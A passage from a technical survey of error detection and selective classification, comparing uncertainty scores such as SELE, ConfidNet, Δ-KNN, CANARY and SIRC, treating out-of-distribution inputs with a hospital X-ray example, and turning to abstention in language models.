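Franc and colleagues tested both methods on 11 classification datasets of numerical measurements. For most datasets, they used 40% of the data to train and tune the classifier, 40% to train and tune the uncertainty score, and 20% for testing. The learned scores were linear functions of the input, with separate weights for each predicted class. With logistic regression as the classifier, SELE had the lowest AURC on nine datasets and the MSP on two. The average ranks among the four scores compared were 1.36 for SELE, 2.36 for the target used by ConfidNet (described below), 2.73 for the MSP and 3.55 for loss regression.

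Loss regression did worse than the MSP on average, even though it has the same guarantee as SELE. One likely reason is that a linear function can rarely equal an error probability but can still rank many inputs correctly.

SELE helped more with support vector machines, which don't output probabilities. Their usual score is the distance from the decision boundary. On a letter recognition dataset, AURC was 0.102 with this distance and 0.061 with SELE.

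### ConfidNet

In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) chose a different target, the probability that the network assigned to the true class. If the network gives an X-ray probabilities of 0.844 for pneumonia, 0.114 for normal and 0.042 for other disease, the target is 0.844 if the patient has pneumonia and 0.114 if the image is normal.

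If the true class has a probability above 1/2, the prediction is correct, because no other class can have a higher probability. With K classes, if the true class has a probability below 1/K, the prediction is wrong, because some other class must have a higher one. Between these values, the prediction can be correct or wrong. For example, with three classes, a true-class probability of 0.40 means a correct prediction if the other probabilities are 0.35 and 0.25, but a wrong one if they are 0.45 and 0.15.

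Nobody knows the true class of a new image, so a second network, ConfidNet, learns to predict the target. It passes the classifier's features through five layers to produce a score c(x) between 0 and 1, and its training minimises

(1/n) Σ (c(xᵢ) − p̂(yᵢ | xᵢ))²,

where p̂(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the softmax probability of the true class. A later stage of training also adjusts a copy of the classifier's feature layers, while the original classifier stays fixed. The guarantees at 1/2 and 1/K hold for the actual target but not for ConfidNet's estimate of it.

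Even with unlimited data, this target doesn't always give the right order. The best prediction is the average target for x,

Σₖ p(k | x) · p̂(k | x).

ConfidNet is trained to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. If the softmax probabilities are correct, the expected value of this target is the sum of their squares, which DOCTOR's α score also uses. An ideal ConfidNet would then rank inputs as α does, which is sometimes wrong. If the classifier instead always gave nearly all the probability to one class, the target would be close to 1 for correct predictions and close to 0 for wrong ones. An ideal ConfidNet would then estimate 1 − e(x), the probability that the prediction is correct, and would rank inputs correctly.

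In the original experiments, ConfidNet beat the MSP, Monte Carlo dropout and a nearest-neighbour method in every setting, and the gains were clearest on small networks and datasets. It did less well in the later FD-Shifts tests.

### Learning which confusions signal an error

DOCTOR's α treats all pairs of classes alike. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, learn a weight for each pair from correct and wrong predictions. Their uncertainty score is

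Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ · pᵢ · pⱼ,

where pᵢ is the softmax probability of class i. If dᵢⱼ is 1 for every pair of different classes, and 0 when i = j, the score is one minus the sum of squared probabilities and ranks inputs as α does.

The training aims for a high average score on wrong predictions and a low one on correct predictions. For two different classes, the best weight is proportional to

max(0, λ · average of pᵢpⱼ over wrong predictions − (1 − λ) · average of pᵢpⱼ over correct predictions),

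where λ sets the balance between the two groups. If the X-ray network's errors often divide the probability between pneumonia and other disease, while its correct predictions seldom do, that pair gets a large weight. This solution gives the best difference in averages for a score of this form and a fixed overall size of the weights. But a large difference in averages doesn't guarantee a good ranking, and the method has no general optimality result for detection.

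At a false rejection rate of 5%, the score had the lowest missed-error rate in 11 of 20 experiments, which covered CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two kinds of network and five ways of training them. The methods had similar failure AUROCs. Like the scores based on logits, this score can't distinguish images that have the same softmax probabilities.

### Comparing distances to correct and wrong examples

Features offer more information, but measuring an input's distance from the training data can fail to detect errors. Many methods use this distance on the assumption that a network is more reliable on familiar inputs. An input that lies where two classes overlap can be close to the training data and still be easy to misclassify.

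Suppose the only feature is a number x, and the network predicts pneumonia when x is positive and normal when it is negative. On labelled images, it was right at −3, −2, −1, −0.3, 0.3, 1, 2 and 3 and wrong at −0.1 and 0.1. Two new images arrive, at 0.05 and 2.5:

| New image | Distance to nearest example | To nearest correct one, u | To nearest wrong one, v | ln v − ln u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −1.6 |
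| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

The first image is closer to the labelled examples, so a plain distance score would give it higher confidence, even though its nearest neighbour is an error. Using only the correct examples doesn't help, since the first image is closer to those too. Comparing u with v ranks the images correctly.

Heng and Soh use this comparison in a score called Δ-KNN. They split the labelled images into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong, then measure the distance from a new image's features to the k-th nearest example in each set. The confidence score is ln v − ln u, as in the table.

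The formula comes from estimating how densely each set of examples fills the space around the new image. If the features have D dimensions, the estimated log-likelihood ratio of correct to wrong is

D · (ln v − ln u) + a constant,

so Δ-KNN ranks inputs by this ratio. It becomes optimal, among rules that use only these features, as both sets grow without limit and k grows too, but more slowly than either set. With hundreds of dimensions and a finite set of errors, the estimate can be poor. In practice Heng and Soh average the log-distances to the nearest 25 neighbours, which works slightly better than using only the k-th.

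Their other score, Δ-MDS, replaces the neighbours with bell-shaped Gaussian distributions. It calculates the average features of the correct and of the wrong predictions for each true class, and how the features in each of the two sets vary around these averages. The score is

min over i of M(z; μᵢ, wrong) − min over i of M(z; μᵢ, correct),

where z is the new image's features, μᵢ is the average for class i in the given set, and M is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which counts a difference for less in directions where the features vary more.

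The optimality proof assumes one Gaussian for the correct predictions and one for the wrong ones. With several classes, each set is a mixture of Gaussians, and the score uses only the nearest component, so it is at best approximately optimal.

Heng and Soh also add either score to the logit margin, weighted so that neither dominates. They give a condition under which the sum of two optimal scores is optimal. But two scores that were both optimal for the same inputs would rank them identically, so if their sum does better, at least one of them was not optimal.

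### How much the distances add

The experiments compared these scores with seven others on ImageNet, altered versions of it, and Amazon product reviews. The table gives AURC multiplied by 100 on the unaltered data. Besides CLIP and EVA, the table includes ResNet-50, a smaller and older network trained only on ImageNet.

| Score | CLIP | EVA | ResNet-50 | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 9.08 | 3.32 | 9.67 | 12.2 |
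| Logit margin | 4.83 | 2.33 | 8.61 | 12.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 11.3 | 4.01 | 21.2 | 20.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 10.5 | 4.00 | 28.8 | 19.4 |
| Δ-MDS | 5.00 | 2.56 | 13.0 | 12.7 |
| Δ-KNN | 4.60 | 2.60 | 15.3 | 12.4 |
| Δ-MDS + logit margin | 4.13 | 2.26 | 8.33 | 12.2 |
| Δ-KNN + logit margin | 3.98 | 2.31 | 8.48 | 12.0 |

Comparing correct and wrong examples gives much better results than plain distance in every column. With CLIP, it cuts the AURC of the nearest-neighbour score by more than half. But neither Δ score alone beats the MSP for ResNet-50 or the reviews.

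Most of the improvement over the MSP on images comes from the logit margin, which needs no labelled errors. Adding the better Δ score to the margin lowers AURC by a further 18% with CLIP, but by only 3% with EVA and ResNet-50. On the reviews, combining Δ-MDS with the MSP gives the best result, 11.9.

Heng and Soh attribute the difference between CLIP and EVA to their training. Ordinary classifier training tends to produce roughly Gaussian features for each class, which suits Δ-MDS, whereas CLIP's training does not. This explanation fits the order of the combined scores in the table, though the scores' AURCs are close for EVA.

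### Detectors from 2026 that read internal activations

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* suggests that plain distances do so badly because the directions in which features vary most are largely the ones that separate the classes, and the MSP already reflects that separation. Averaged over 77 altered ImageNet test sets, plain nearest-neighbour distance on a vision transformer had a failure AUROC of 0.494, about the same as chance, compared with 0.854 for the MSP.

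The paper's own detector, CANARY, discards those directions before measuring any distances:

1. Using only training images that the classifier gets right, find the 512 directions in which the features vary most, and remove them.
2. For a new image, measure the distance from what remains to the 100th nearest such image in the predicted class.
3. Convert this distance and the MSP to percentiles among the correct predictions on a validation set, arranged so that higher means more typical of a correct prediction.
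4. Add the logarithms of the two percentiles, with a weight tuned on the validation set.

Labelled errors affect only the weight, so a small number of them can distort little. CANARY's failure AUROC was at least as high as the MSP's in 379 of 385 comparisons, across five networks and the same 77 test sets, and at most 0.0002 lower in the other six.

CANARY's gains were also small, with average failure AUROC rising from 0.8537 to 0.8545 on the vision transformer and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 on EfficientNet-B4, where the MSP was weaker. CANARY helps most where the MSP ranks predictions badly, but Cattelan and Silva corrected the ranking for many such classifiers using only logits. The 19 competing methods included neither the logit margin nor the p-norm score, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain required the features. CANARY also misses errors on inputs whose features are typical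 of the wrong class.

Training a detector directly on labelled errors, with features from many layers, has been much less stable. In *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, Arunan (2026) treats a network's activations as signals and trains a detector with 1.3 million parameters on features such as their frequency content. On CIFAR-10, its failure AUROC averaged 79.0% over three random starting points, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. The individual results were 90.9%, 50.0% (no better than chance) and 96.2%.

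The comparison with the MSP is also doubtful. Arunan reports a failure AUROC of 50.5% for the MSP on CIFAR-10, while *ShiftGuard* reports 92.3%, and Hendrycks and Gimpel reported 93% a decade earlier. Arunan also trained and tested the detector on errors from the validation set, which could overstate its performance.

A detector can also detect something unusual inside a network without predicting whether the network will fail. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), detectors using two language models' activations detected deliberately inserted errors with AUROCs above 0.98, but predicted whether the errors would lead to a wrong answer with AUROCs of only 0.49 and 0.53.

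### Few errors, and often the wrong ones

The more accurate a classifier is, the fewer mistakes an error predictor has to learn from. A network with an error rate of 1% makes about ten errors on 1,000 new images. *ShiftGuard*'s CIFAR-10 network had an error rate of about 7%, and it made 76 errors on the 1,000 images set aside for fitting the combined scores.

*ShiftGuard* used those images to fit a logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum into a probability of error. With the MSP and the entropy as inputs, the regression had a failure AUROC of 0.9235, about the same as the MSP alone. Adding the distance from the average features of the predicted class lowered this to 0.881, even though the distance alone had an AUROC of 0.822 and so contained information about errors. One possible reason for the drop is that logistic regression fits probabilities rather than the ranking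 that AUROC measures. The experiment used only one trained network, so the size of the drop may not be typical.

The classifier's training set is much larger, but the classifier's errors on it can be misleading. Suppose the hospital's network has memorised its training images, including those in group D, and labels them all correctly. Loss regression would then learn an error probability of zero for group D, even though the network mislabels 60% of new images in that group. Fisher consistency does not prevent this, because it assumes that the classifier was fixed before it saw the examples used to learn the score.

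The methods deal with this in different ways:

| Method | Source of its labelled errors | Labelled examples needed beyond the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Loss regression and SELE | New examples | 40% of most datasets in the tests |
| ConfidNet | The classifier's training set | None |
| Dadalto and colleagues' score | Part of the test set | Hundreds to a few thousand |
| Δ-MDS and Δ-KNN | A labelled training set | None, if the training set has enough errors |
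| CANARY | A validation set | 50,000 for ImageNet |

Franc and colleagues avoid memorised examples altogether, but the data they use to learn the score could have made the classifier more accurate. Learning the score may also take many examples. In a further test, they predicted how large a program's errors would be when locating points on faces, using 3,484 labelled images to learn 2,448 weights. SELE's AURC was still falling as they added images.

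ConfidNet's target, the true-class probability, makes better use of a small number of errors because it also distinguishes between correct predictions. Two correct predictions can have true-class probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99, while the error indicator is 0 for both. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that this finer target improves error detection when errors are very scarce. The target doesn't remove the bias from memorisation, because a network that has memorised its training set gives the true class of nearly every training example a probability close to 1.

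The same bias may help to explain Heng and Soh's results. They used the mistakes that each network made on ImageNet's training images. CLIP had not trained on ImageNet's labels, so its mistakes on these images should resemble its mistakes on new images. ResNet-50 had trained on the labels, and its Δ scores were worse than its MSP. But EVA had trained on them too, and its Δ scores were better than its MSP, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation. Plain distances also did especially badly on ResNet-50, which suggests that its features are less suitable for measuring distance.

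Heng and Soh also varied the number of labelled images for CLIP. The logit margin alone had an AURC of 0.0483. Adding Δ-KNN lowered this to 0.0481 with 0.1% of ImageNet's training images (about 1,300), 0.0458 with 1%, and 0.0398 with 50%. Δ-MDS needs more examples because it estimates averages for each class. Adding it to the margin raised AURC to 0.105 with 1% of the images but lowered it to 0.0419 with 10%.

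Cattelan and Silva needed only 500 labelled images to get nearly all the benefit of their p-norm score. A hospital whose classifier has three classes may need fewer examples than ImageNet, which has a thousand. Still, if the hospital has only 1,000 labelled images that its network hasn't trained on, it should first use them to choose a score based on the logits. It should add a feature-based score only if that lowers AURC on images that weren't used to choose either score.

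## Inputs from outside the training distribution

The hospital chose its score and threshold using chest X-rays like those in the network's training data. In use, the network may also receive chest X-rays from a new scanner, or a shoulder X-ray sent by mistake. The new scanner's images look different, but the network can still label them correctly because they show normal lungs, pneumonia or other disease, whereas none of its labels is correct for the shoulder X-ray.

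*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) sorts errors into three types. Type A errors occur on inputs from the training distribution, Type B errors on inputs that belong to no known class, and Type C errors on inputs of a known class that look different from the training examples. Below, "insiders" are inputs from the training distribution and "outsiders" are inputs that belong to no known class.

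A change in appearance is usually called covariate shift. Strictly, this means that p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. For a fixed classifier, e(x) then stays the same too, so the ideal ranking does not change. But the estimate of e(x) can get worse, because a score tuned on photographs of cats may poorly predict how often the network mislabels paintings of cats. Heng and Soh, who give this example, instead define covariate shift as a change in p(x) that leaves the class frequencies p(y) unchanged. Under their definition, e(x) can change, so the old ranking can become wrong.

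### Detecting outsiders is not detecting errors

Suppose the hospital receives these 130 images:

| Source | Images | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chest, old scanner | 100 | 13 |
| Chest, new scanner | 20 | 4 |
| Shoulder | 10 | 10 |

Of the 130 labels, 27 are wrong. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images withholds 30 labels, 16 of them correct, and issues the other 100, 13 of them wrong. A perfect detector of shoulders issues 120 labels, 17 of them wrong. A perfect error detector withholds only the 27 wrong labels and issues the 103 correct ones. Liang and colleagues therefore treat out-of-distribution detection as a weaker form of selective classification.

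Improving a detector of out-of-distribution inputs can make it worse at detecting classification errors. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) explains why. The detector has to separate out-of-distribution inputs from all in-distribution inputs, including misclassified ones. Giving the misclassified ones higher confidence can improve that separation, but a selective classifier should reject them.

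They found this effect in the energy score, ln Σ exp(zₖ), a smooth version of the maximum logit. Their network classified images into 200 ImageNet classes, and one set of out-of-distribution images came from iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs. Energy separated these images from in-distribution ones better than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) did. But it was no better at separating them from correct predictions (AUROC of 94.1%, against 94.2% for MSP), and it was much worse at separating in-distribution errors from correct predictions (82.1% against 90.4%). Its advantage came entirely from assigning higher confidence to the network's in-distribution errors.

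### Which inputs count towards coverage

Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities of insiders and outsiders, and let g(x) = p_out(x)/p_in(x). If k outsiders arrive per insider, there are k·g(x) outsiders for each insider at x. Let e(x) now refer to insiders only. If every accepted outsider counts as an error, accepting the inputs at x adds e(x) + k·g(x) errors per insider at x.

By the general theorem of Průša and Franc, the best rule accepts inputs in order of errors per unit of whatever the coverage requirement counts. If it counts all inputs, accepting x adds 1 + kg units of coverage per insider, so the best rule ranks by

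(e + kg) / (1 + kg).

If it counts only insiders, accepting x adds one unit, so the best rule ranks by

e + kg.

These rankings can differ, for example when k is 1 and there are two groups of 100 chest X-rays. The network mislabels 50 X-rays in the first group, and no shoulder image resembles any X-ray in that group. It mislabels only 10 in the second group, but the rejector can't distinguish that group from 60 shoulder images.

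| Group | e | g | Wrong labels / all labels issued | Wrong labels / chest X-rays accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 | 50/100 = 0.50 | 50/100 = 0.50 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.6 | 70/160 = 0.44 | 70/100 = 0.70 |

A hospital that counts all images should reject the first group before the second. One that counts only chest X-rays should do the opposite.

The expression (e + kg)/(1 + kg) is the probability that the label on x is wrong in the mixed population. An error detector for that population ranks inputs by the odds of error, (e + kg)/(1 − e), which gives the same order. Detection and rejection are therefore still the same task when some inputs come from outside the training distribution, provided that coverage counts every input. If coverage counts only inputs from the training distribution, the two tasks are no longer the same, even with a fixed classifier and equal error costs.

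The right rejection rule depends on whether rejecting an input from outside the training distribution has a cost. If a radiologist has to open every rejected image at a cost d, the hospital should reject x when (e + kg)/(1 + kg) > d. If a clerk sends shoulder images back at no cost, the hospital should reject x when e + kg > d. With d = 0.6, the hospital should accept the second group if a radiologist opens the rejected images, but reject it if a clerk sends the shoulder images back.

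The ranking also depends on how many inputs come from outside the training distribution. When k is below 2/3, both rules reject the first group before the second, and when k is above 4/3, both reject the second group first. The rules disagree only when k is between these two values.

### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis define the task as selective classification on a mixture of inputs from inside and outside the training distribution. The loss is w for accepting an input from outside the distribution, 1 − w for accepting a misclassified input from inside it, and 0 for accepting a correctly classified one. The risk is the average loss over all accepted inputs. The user can choose w but has no control over k and probably knows little about it.

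Their method, SIRC, combines a score that is good at detecting insider errors with one that helps to detect outsiders. With the MSP as the first score and s₂ as the second, its uncertainty score is

(1 − MSP) · (1 + exp(−b(s₂ − a))).

The parameters a and b are set using only inputs from the training distribution. Over these inputs, a is three standard deviations below the mean of s₂, and b is one divided by the standard deviation. One choice for s₂ is Residual, which measures how much of an input's features lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. The more that lies outside, the lower s₂ is.

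If an image has an MSP of 0.90 and an average s₂, the second factor is 1.05 and the uncertainty is 0.105, close to the 0.10 given by the MSP alone. If its s₂ is instead five standard deviations below average, the factor is 8.39 and the uncertainty is 0.84. SIRC therefore leaves the ranking of typical in-distribution inputs nearly unchanged and lowers confidence in inputs with unusually low s₂.

The table gives averages over nine sets of inputs from outside the training distribution, which range from ordinary photographs to tissue slides and random noise. Each threshold rejects 5% of the correct predictions.

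| Score | Insider errors accepted | Outsiders accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% |
| Residual | 96.5% | 79.0% |
| SIRC with MSP and Residual | 52.1% | 35.0% |

SIRC accepts about as few out-of-distribution inputs as the energy score does, and no more misclassified in-distribution inputs than the MSP. It also loses little when its second score fails. On colonoscopy images, the Residual score did worse than chance, but SIRC accepted 27.3% of the images, compared with 26.5% for the MSP.

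SIRC's weakness is that it multiplies 1 − MSP by a factor based on s₂, so a very high MSP can keep the uncertainty low even for a strange image. If the network gives such an image an MSP of 0.999 and the factor is 8.39, the uncertainty is about 0.008, and SIRC accepts the image before an ordinary chest X-ray with an MSP of 0.90. The order reverses only if the strange image's s₂ is more than about 7.6 standard deviations below average.

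### Why the best rule adds the two quantities

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive the optimal rule when the system may reject at most a given share of all inputs. They minimise

(1 − w) · P_in(wrong and accepted) + w · P_out(accepted).

Let q be the share of outsiders among all inputs, and let λ be the price of using up the rejection budget. Relative to p_in(x), accepting x costs (1 − w)·e + w·g and rejecting it costs λ·[(1 − q) + q·g]. The best rule rejects x when accepting costs more, which means when

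(1 − w) · e + (w − λq) · g > λ(1 − q).

The optimal classifier is the Bayes classifier for inputs from the training distribution, so e is one minus the largest class probability. The rejection rule becomes Chow's rule when the weighted sum gives no weight to inputs from outside that distribution, and a threshold on the density ratio when it gives no weight to errors. SIRC multiplies its two scores instead of adding them, so Narasimhan and colleagues conclude that it is suboptimal in general.

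The weight on g contains λ, so it depends on the rejection budget. A smaller budget means a higher λ and less weight on g, so no single weighted sum is best at every coverage. If w equals q, so that all errors count the same, the rule simplifies to (e + kg)/(1 + kg) > λ, and this ratio gives one ranking for all budgets.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa, in *SCOD*, count coverage over insiders only. They minimise (1 − w) times the selective risk on insiders plus w times the share of outsiders accepted. If the required insider coverage is ρ, the optimal score is

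r(x) + [wρ / (1 − w)] · g(x),

for any fixed classifier, not just the Bayes classifier. Here one sum works for every input and the rule doesn't contain k, which they consider an advantage because the share of outsiders is usually unknown and changes over time. But a hospital that wants each accepted outsider to count as one error has to set the bracket equal to k. It still has to estimate k in order to choose w.

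### A case in which the MSP has no information

Suppose a disease was absent from the training data, and two images have these true probabilities:

| | Normal | Pneumonia | Other known disease | New disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.57 | 0.285 | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| Second image | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

A network trained on only three classes learns the class probabilities for inputs from the training distribution. These are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for both images, so the MSP is 0.60 for both, but the predicted label is right with probability 0.57 for the first image and 0.06 for the second. If the network has learned these class probabilities perfectly, no function of them, including a threshold on the MSP, can separate the two images.

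Narasimhan and colleagues use cases like this to prove that rejecting by MSP can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions. Their published proof swaps "accept" and "reject" in places, but the MSP rule does disagree with the optimal rule. They also misleadingly describe the optimal rule as the exact opposite of the MSP rule, since it rejects an image when its MSP is above a certain threshold. That threshold differs from image to image, and the inequality only restates that the new disease is too probable. In another of their examples, with three known classes and one new one, images from the new class do get higher MSPs than images from the known classes, so a threshold on the MSP would wrongly reject the known-class images first.

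### What a rejector has to know about outsiders

The ratio g(x) contains p_out(x), and training data from known classes carry no information about p_out(x). Franc, Paplham and Prusa prove that no algorithm that uses only insiders, however many, can come close to the best rule for every possible source of outsiders. The best rejector depends on whether the outsiders will be shoulders or photographs of the ceiling, but the training data are the same in both cases. A method without outsider data can still work, but it has to assume something about what outsiders look like.

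One remedy is to collect unlabelled images from the network in use. If a share q of them are outsiders, their density divided by that of insiders is

1 − q + q·g(x).

A second classifier is trained to tell these images from the training images. It estimates this ratio, from which we can solve for g, the missing quantity. Narasimhan and colleagues estimate q from images that certainly come from the training distribution, for which g is zero and the ratio is 1 − q. Franc, Paplham and Prusa estimate q as an extra parameter of the second classifier.

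In the experiments by Narasimhan and colleagues, half of the test images were outsiders and w was 0.75, so an accepted outsider cost three times as much as an accepted error. The researchers assumed that the share of outsiders was known. For a CIFAR-100 network, the areas under the curve of this risk were as follows, with lower being better:

| Rejector | House numbers as outsiders | Scenes as outsiders |
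|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.307 | 0.338 |
| SIRC with Residual | 0.258 | 0.333 |
| Weighted sum of MSP and Residual | 0.205 | 0.324 |
| Learned sum, trained with other outsiders | 0.289 | 0.305 |
| Learned sum, trained with the same outsiders | 0.221 | 0.199 |

Training on out-of-distribution images of the same kind as those in the test greatly improved the learned rule's performance on scenes, even though such images made up only 10% of the unlabelled training set. On house numbers, the learned rule did worse than SIRC when it was trained on a different kind of out-of-distribution image.

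On ImageNet, without outsiders in training, the weighted sum with Residual beat SIRC with Residual on five of eight outsider sets. On photographs of celebrities, for example, its area was 0.145, compared with 0.178 for SIRC. It lost on the other three sets, where even the plain MSP did better. In the worst case, the area was 0.378 for the weighted sum and 0.325 for MSP. These losses are consistent with the theorem, which requires the true density ratio, because Residual is only a stand-in for that ratio. Adding a bad estimate of g can do more harm than using it as a multiplier, as SIRC does.

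Franc, Paplham and Prusa found larger gains with a learned g. On five outsider sets for ImageNet, the area under their risk curve was 4.2% to 7.4% for the sum, compared with 8.0% to 14.3% for SIRC with the same g. However, they had trained the rejector on other images from the same outsider sets, and a hospital can't count on having such images.

Much of SIRC's deficit also came from its default settings. When the researchers tuned both rules on the test images, with g learned from pure outsider data, SIRC's results ranged from 4.8% to 7.5% and the sum's from 4.0% to 6.7%, though SIRC was slightly ahead on one set. When they replaced the learned g with existing outsider scores, the best version of SIRC beat the best sum on two of the five sets.

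### Pooling all errors

Heng and Soh use a likelihood ratio in which p(x | correct) covers every input that the classifier gets right and p(x | wrong) covers every input that it gets wrong, whether or not the input comes from the training distribution. They consider this simpler than the approaches of Xia and Bouganis and of Narasimhan and colleagues.

In the notation above, p(x | wrong) is proportional to p_in(x)·(e + kg) and p(x | correct) to p_in(x)·(1 − e). Their ratio ranks inputs by (e + kg)/(1 − e), which is optimal when coverage counts all inputs. The density ratio is part of p(x | wrong), so the hospital would need examples of the outsiders in about the right proportion to estimate that distribution. Δ-MDS and Δ-KNN estimate it from mistakes on ordinary training images, so they have no data on outsiders, although the ideal ratio accounts for them.

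Liang and colleagues also define coverage and selective risk over all the inputs a classifier receives, and call the task generalised selective classification. They present treating all three error types together as new, but FD-Shifts had tested confidence scores on all three types two years earlier. They recommend the logit margin and a geometric version of it. The geometric margin divides each class's logit by the length of that class's weight vector, which gives the distance of the features from that class's boundary plane. It then subtracts the second-largest distance from the largest.

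They illustrate the advantage with four overlapping clouds of points in a plane. The margin rejects points near the boundaries between classes, while the MSP rejects points near the centre, where all four classes meet. The margin did better on the original points and when they moved the points slightly, but it lost this advantage at high coverage when they moved them a lot. The comparison is unfair to the MSP because the logits are too small. Multiplying them by about 6.7, the reciprocal of each cloud's variance, makes the softmax outputs equal to the true class probabilities, and the MSP is then the ideal score for the original points.

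The results on real images are more convincing. Liang and colleagues tested EVA, which is 88.8% accurate on ImageNet, on 50,000 ordinary images mixed with 17,256 from outside the training distribution. If every image from outside the distribution counts as an error, the error rate at full coverage is about 34%. For most scores, including the MSP, the selective risk rose sharply as coverage approached zero and ended near 34%. Only the two margins and a nearest-neighbour score avoided this. With the other scores, a hospital that set a very strict threshold would issue few labels and get a larger share of them wrong than with a looser threshold.

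### A threshold set before the shift

Liang and colleagues measure whole curves on the test data and leave the choice of threshold to future work. Xia and Bouganis set theirs on insiders so that it accepts 95% of correct predictions. Outsiders can't change that percentage, because no prediction on them is correct, but they can ruin the selective risk. The network's error rate on insiders was 19.0%, so the averages in the earlier table imply these selective risks:

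| Outsiders per 100 insiders | MSP | SIRC with Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 15.6% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 40.9% | 36.8% |

A better score slows the rise but can't keep the risk at its original level.

A change in appearance can have a similar effect. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) measures this on CIFAR-10 images with five levels of corruption and on Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides whose test images come from a different hospital than the training images. As the shift grew, accuracy on accepted inputs fell further below that of a perfect ranking, and the study concludes that abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs. The growing gap doesn't prove that the ranking got worse, because the gap, like excess AURC, also depends on the classifier's overall accuracy. In either case, the user gets more errors among accepted inputs than expected when the threshold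 was set.

Rabanser and Papernot list several countermeasures. A hospital can test statistically whether new features differ from old ones, give more weight to calibration images that resemble the new ones, fine-tune the network on new examples, or adapt it during use. The last two change the classifier and therefore its errors, so the hospital has to set the threshold again.

Weighting can restore a guarantee only if the calibration data contain images like the new ones. If the hospital calibrated only on chest X-rays, weighting can't help with shoulder images, because chest X-rays provide no evidence about shoulders, however they are weighted.

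Separate thresholds for each kind of input have a similar problem. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which studies object detection with laser scanners, notes that a guarantee for a subset becomes uninformative when the subset contains few examples. This partly explains why Zhou and Wang lost so much coverage when they used the strictest group's threshold for every group. Each group had only 200 calibration cases, and certifying a 20% error rate required about 39 accepted cases with no errors, which the hardest group rarely had. When they used the strictest group's threshold without a statistical bound, they still missed the target in 20% to 23% of trials.

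PQ learning provides theoretical guarantees under arbitrary distribution shifts for classifiers that may abstain. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes it as a way around results that rule out such guarantees for classifiers that must answer every input. PQ learning limits errors on the new population but limits rejections only on the old one. A system can therefore meet both limits by rejecting every new image if the new images are nothing like the old ones.

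## Error detection and abstention in language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time instead of choosing a label from a fixed list. The results for classifiers still apply once the answer is fixed and someone can mark it right or wrong. Suppose the hospital's staff send written questions to such a model. Let x be the pair of a question and the model's answer, and let e(x) be the probability that the answer is wrong. Under the same assumptions as before, the best detector and the best rejector both rank these pairs by e(x).

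### Sampled answers and imperfect markers

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a model answers a question about a drug's dose correctly in 80% of attempts. A score that depends only on the question assigns the right and wrong answers the same error probability, 0.20. Distinguishing them requires a score that also depends on the answer.

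Semantic entropy, a common score, depends only on the question and the model. To compute it, one draws several extra answers, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates

−Σ p_c ln p_c,

where p_c is the share of the extra answers in group c. If eight of ten extra answers have one meaning and two have another, the semantic entropy is 0.50, whichever of the two the staff received. It is 0 when all ten agree, and a higher value means lower confidence. The studies below mostly avoid this problem by generating the answer they evaluate with little or no randomness.

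Free-text answers also need to be graded. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, used a second language model to grade each answer against a reference. The second model agreed with human graders on 91% of a sample of 300 outputs. In 25 of its 27 mistakes, it gave no credit for a correct answer.

Mistakes like these can make a good confidence score look bad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the score ranks all 100 below every correct answer, and the marker marks a random 5% of the correct answers wrong. The marker then counts 45 errors among the top 900 answers. Selective risk at 90% coverage appears to be 5% instead of 0, and failure AUROC appears to be 0.845 instead of 1. If 500 of the answers were wrong, the same marker would lower the AUROC only to 0.976, so these mistakes matter most for accurate models.

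### What a balanced test leaves out

Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. A detector that catches 80% of the errors and rejects 20% of the correct answers gives these results:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Share of withheld answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 65% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 5% | 77% | 1.3% | 17% |

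Failure AUROC can be the same in all three rows because it doesn't depend on how common errors are. If only 5% of answers are wrong in actual use, a balanced test greatly overstates the selective risk. It also overstates the share of withheld answers that are wrong, since in use more than four in five of them would have been correct.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested detectors on both a balanced set and a realistic one. They studied confident answers, meaning those whose tokens had an average (geometric mean) probability of at least 0.95. The questions came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. The balanced set had 500 correct and 500 wrong confident answers per model, and the realistic set had all the confident answers. The detector in the table is the entropy of the model's final token probabilities:

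| Model | Failure AUROC, balanced set | Accuracy, all confident answers | Accuracy at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.686 | 74.6% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.732 | 73.8% | 79.3% |

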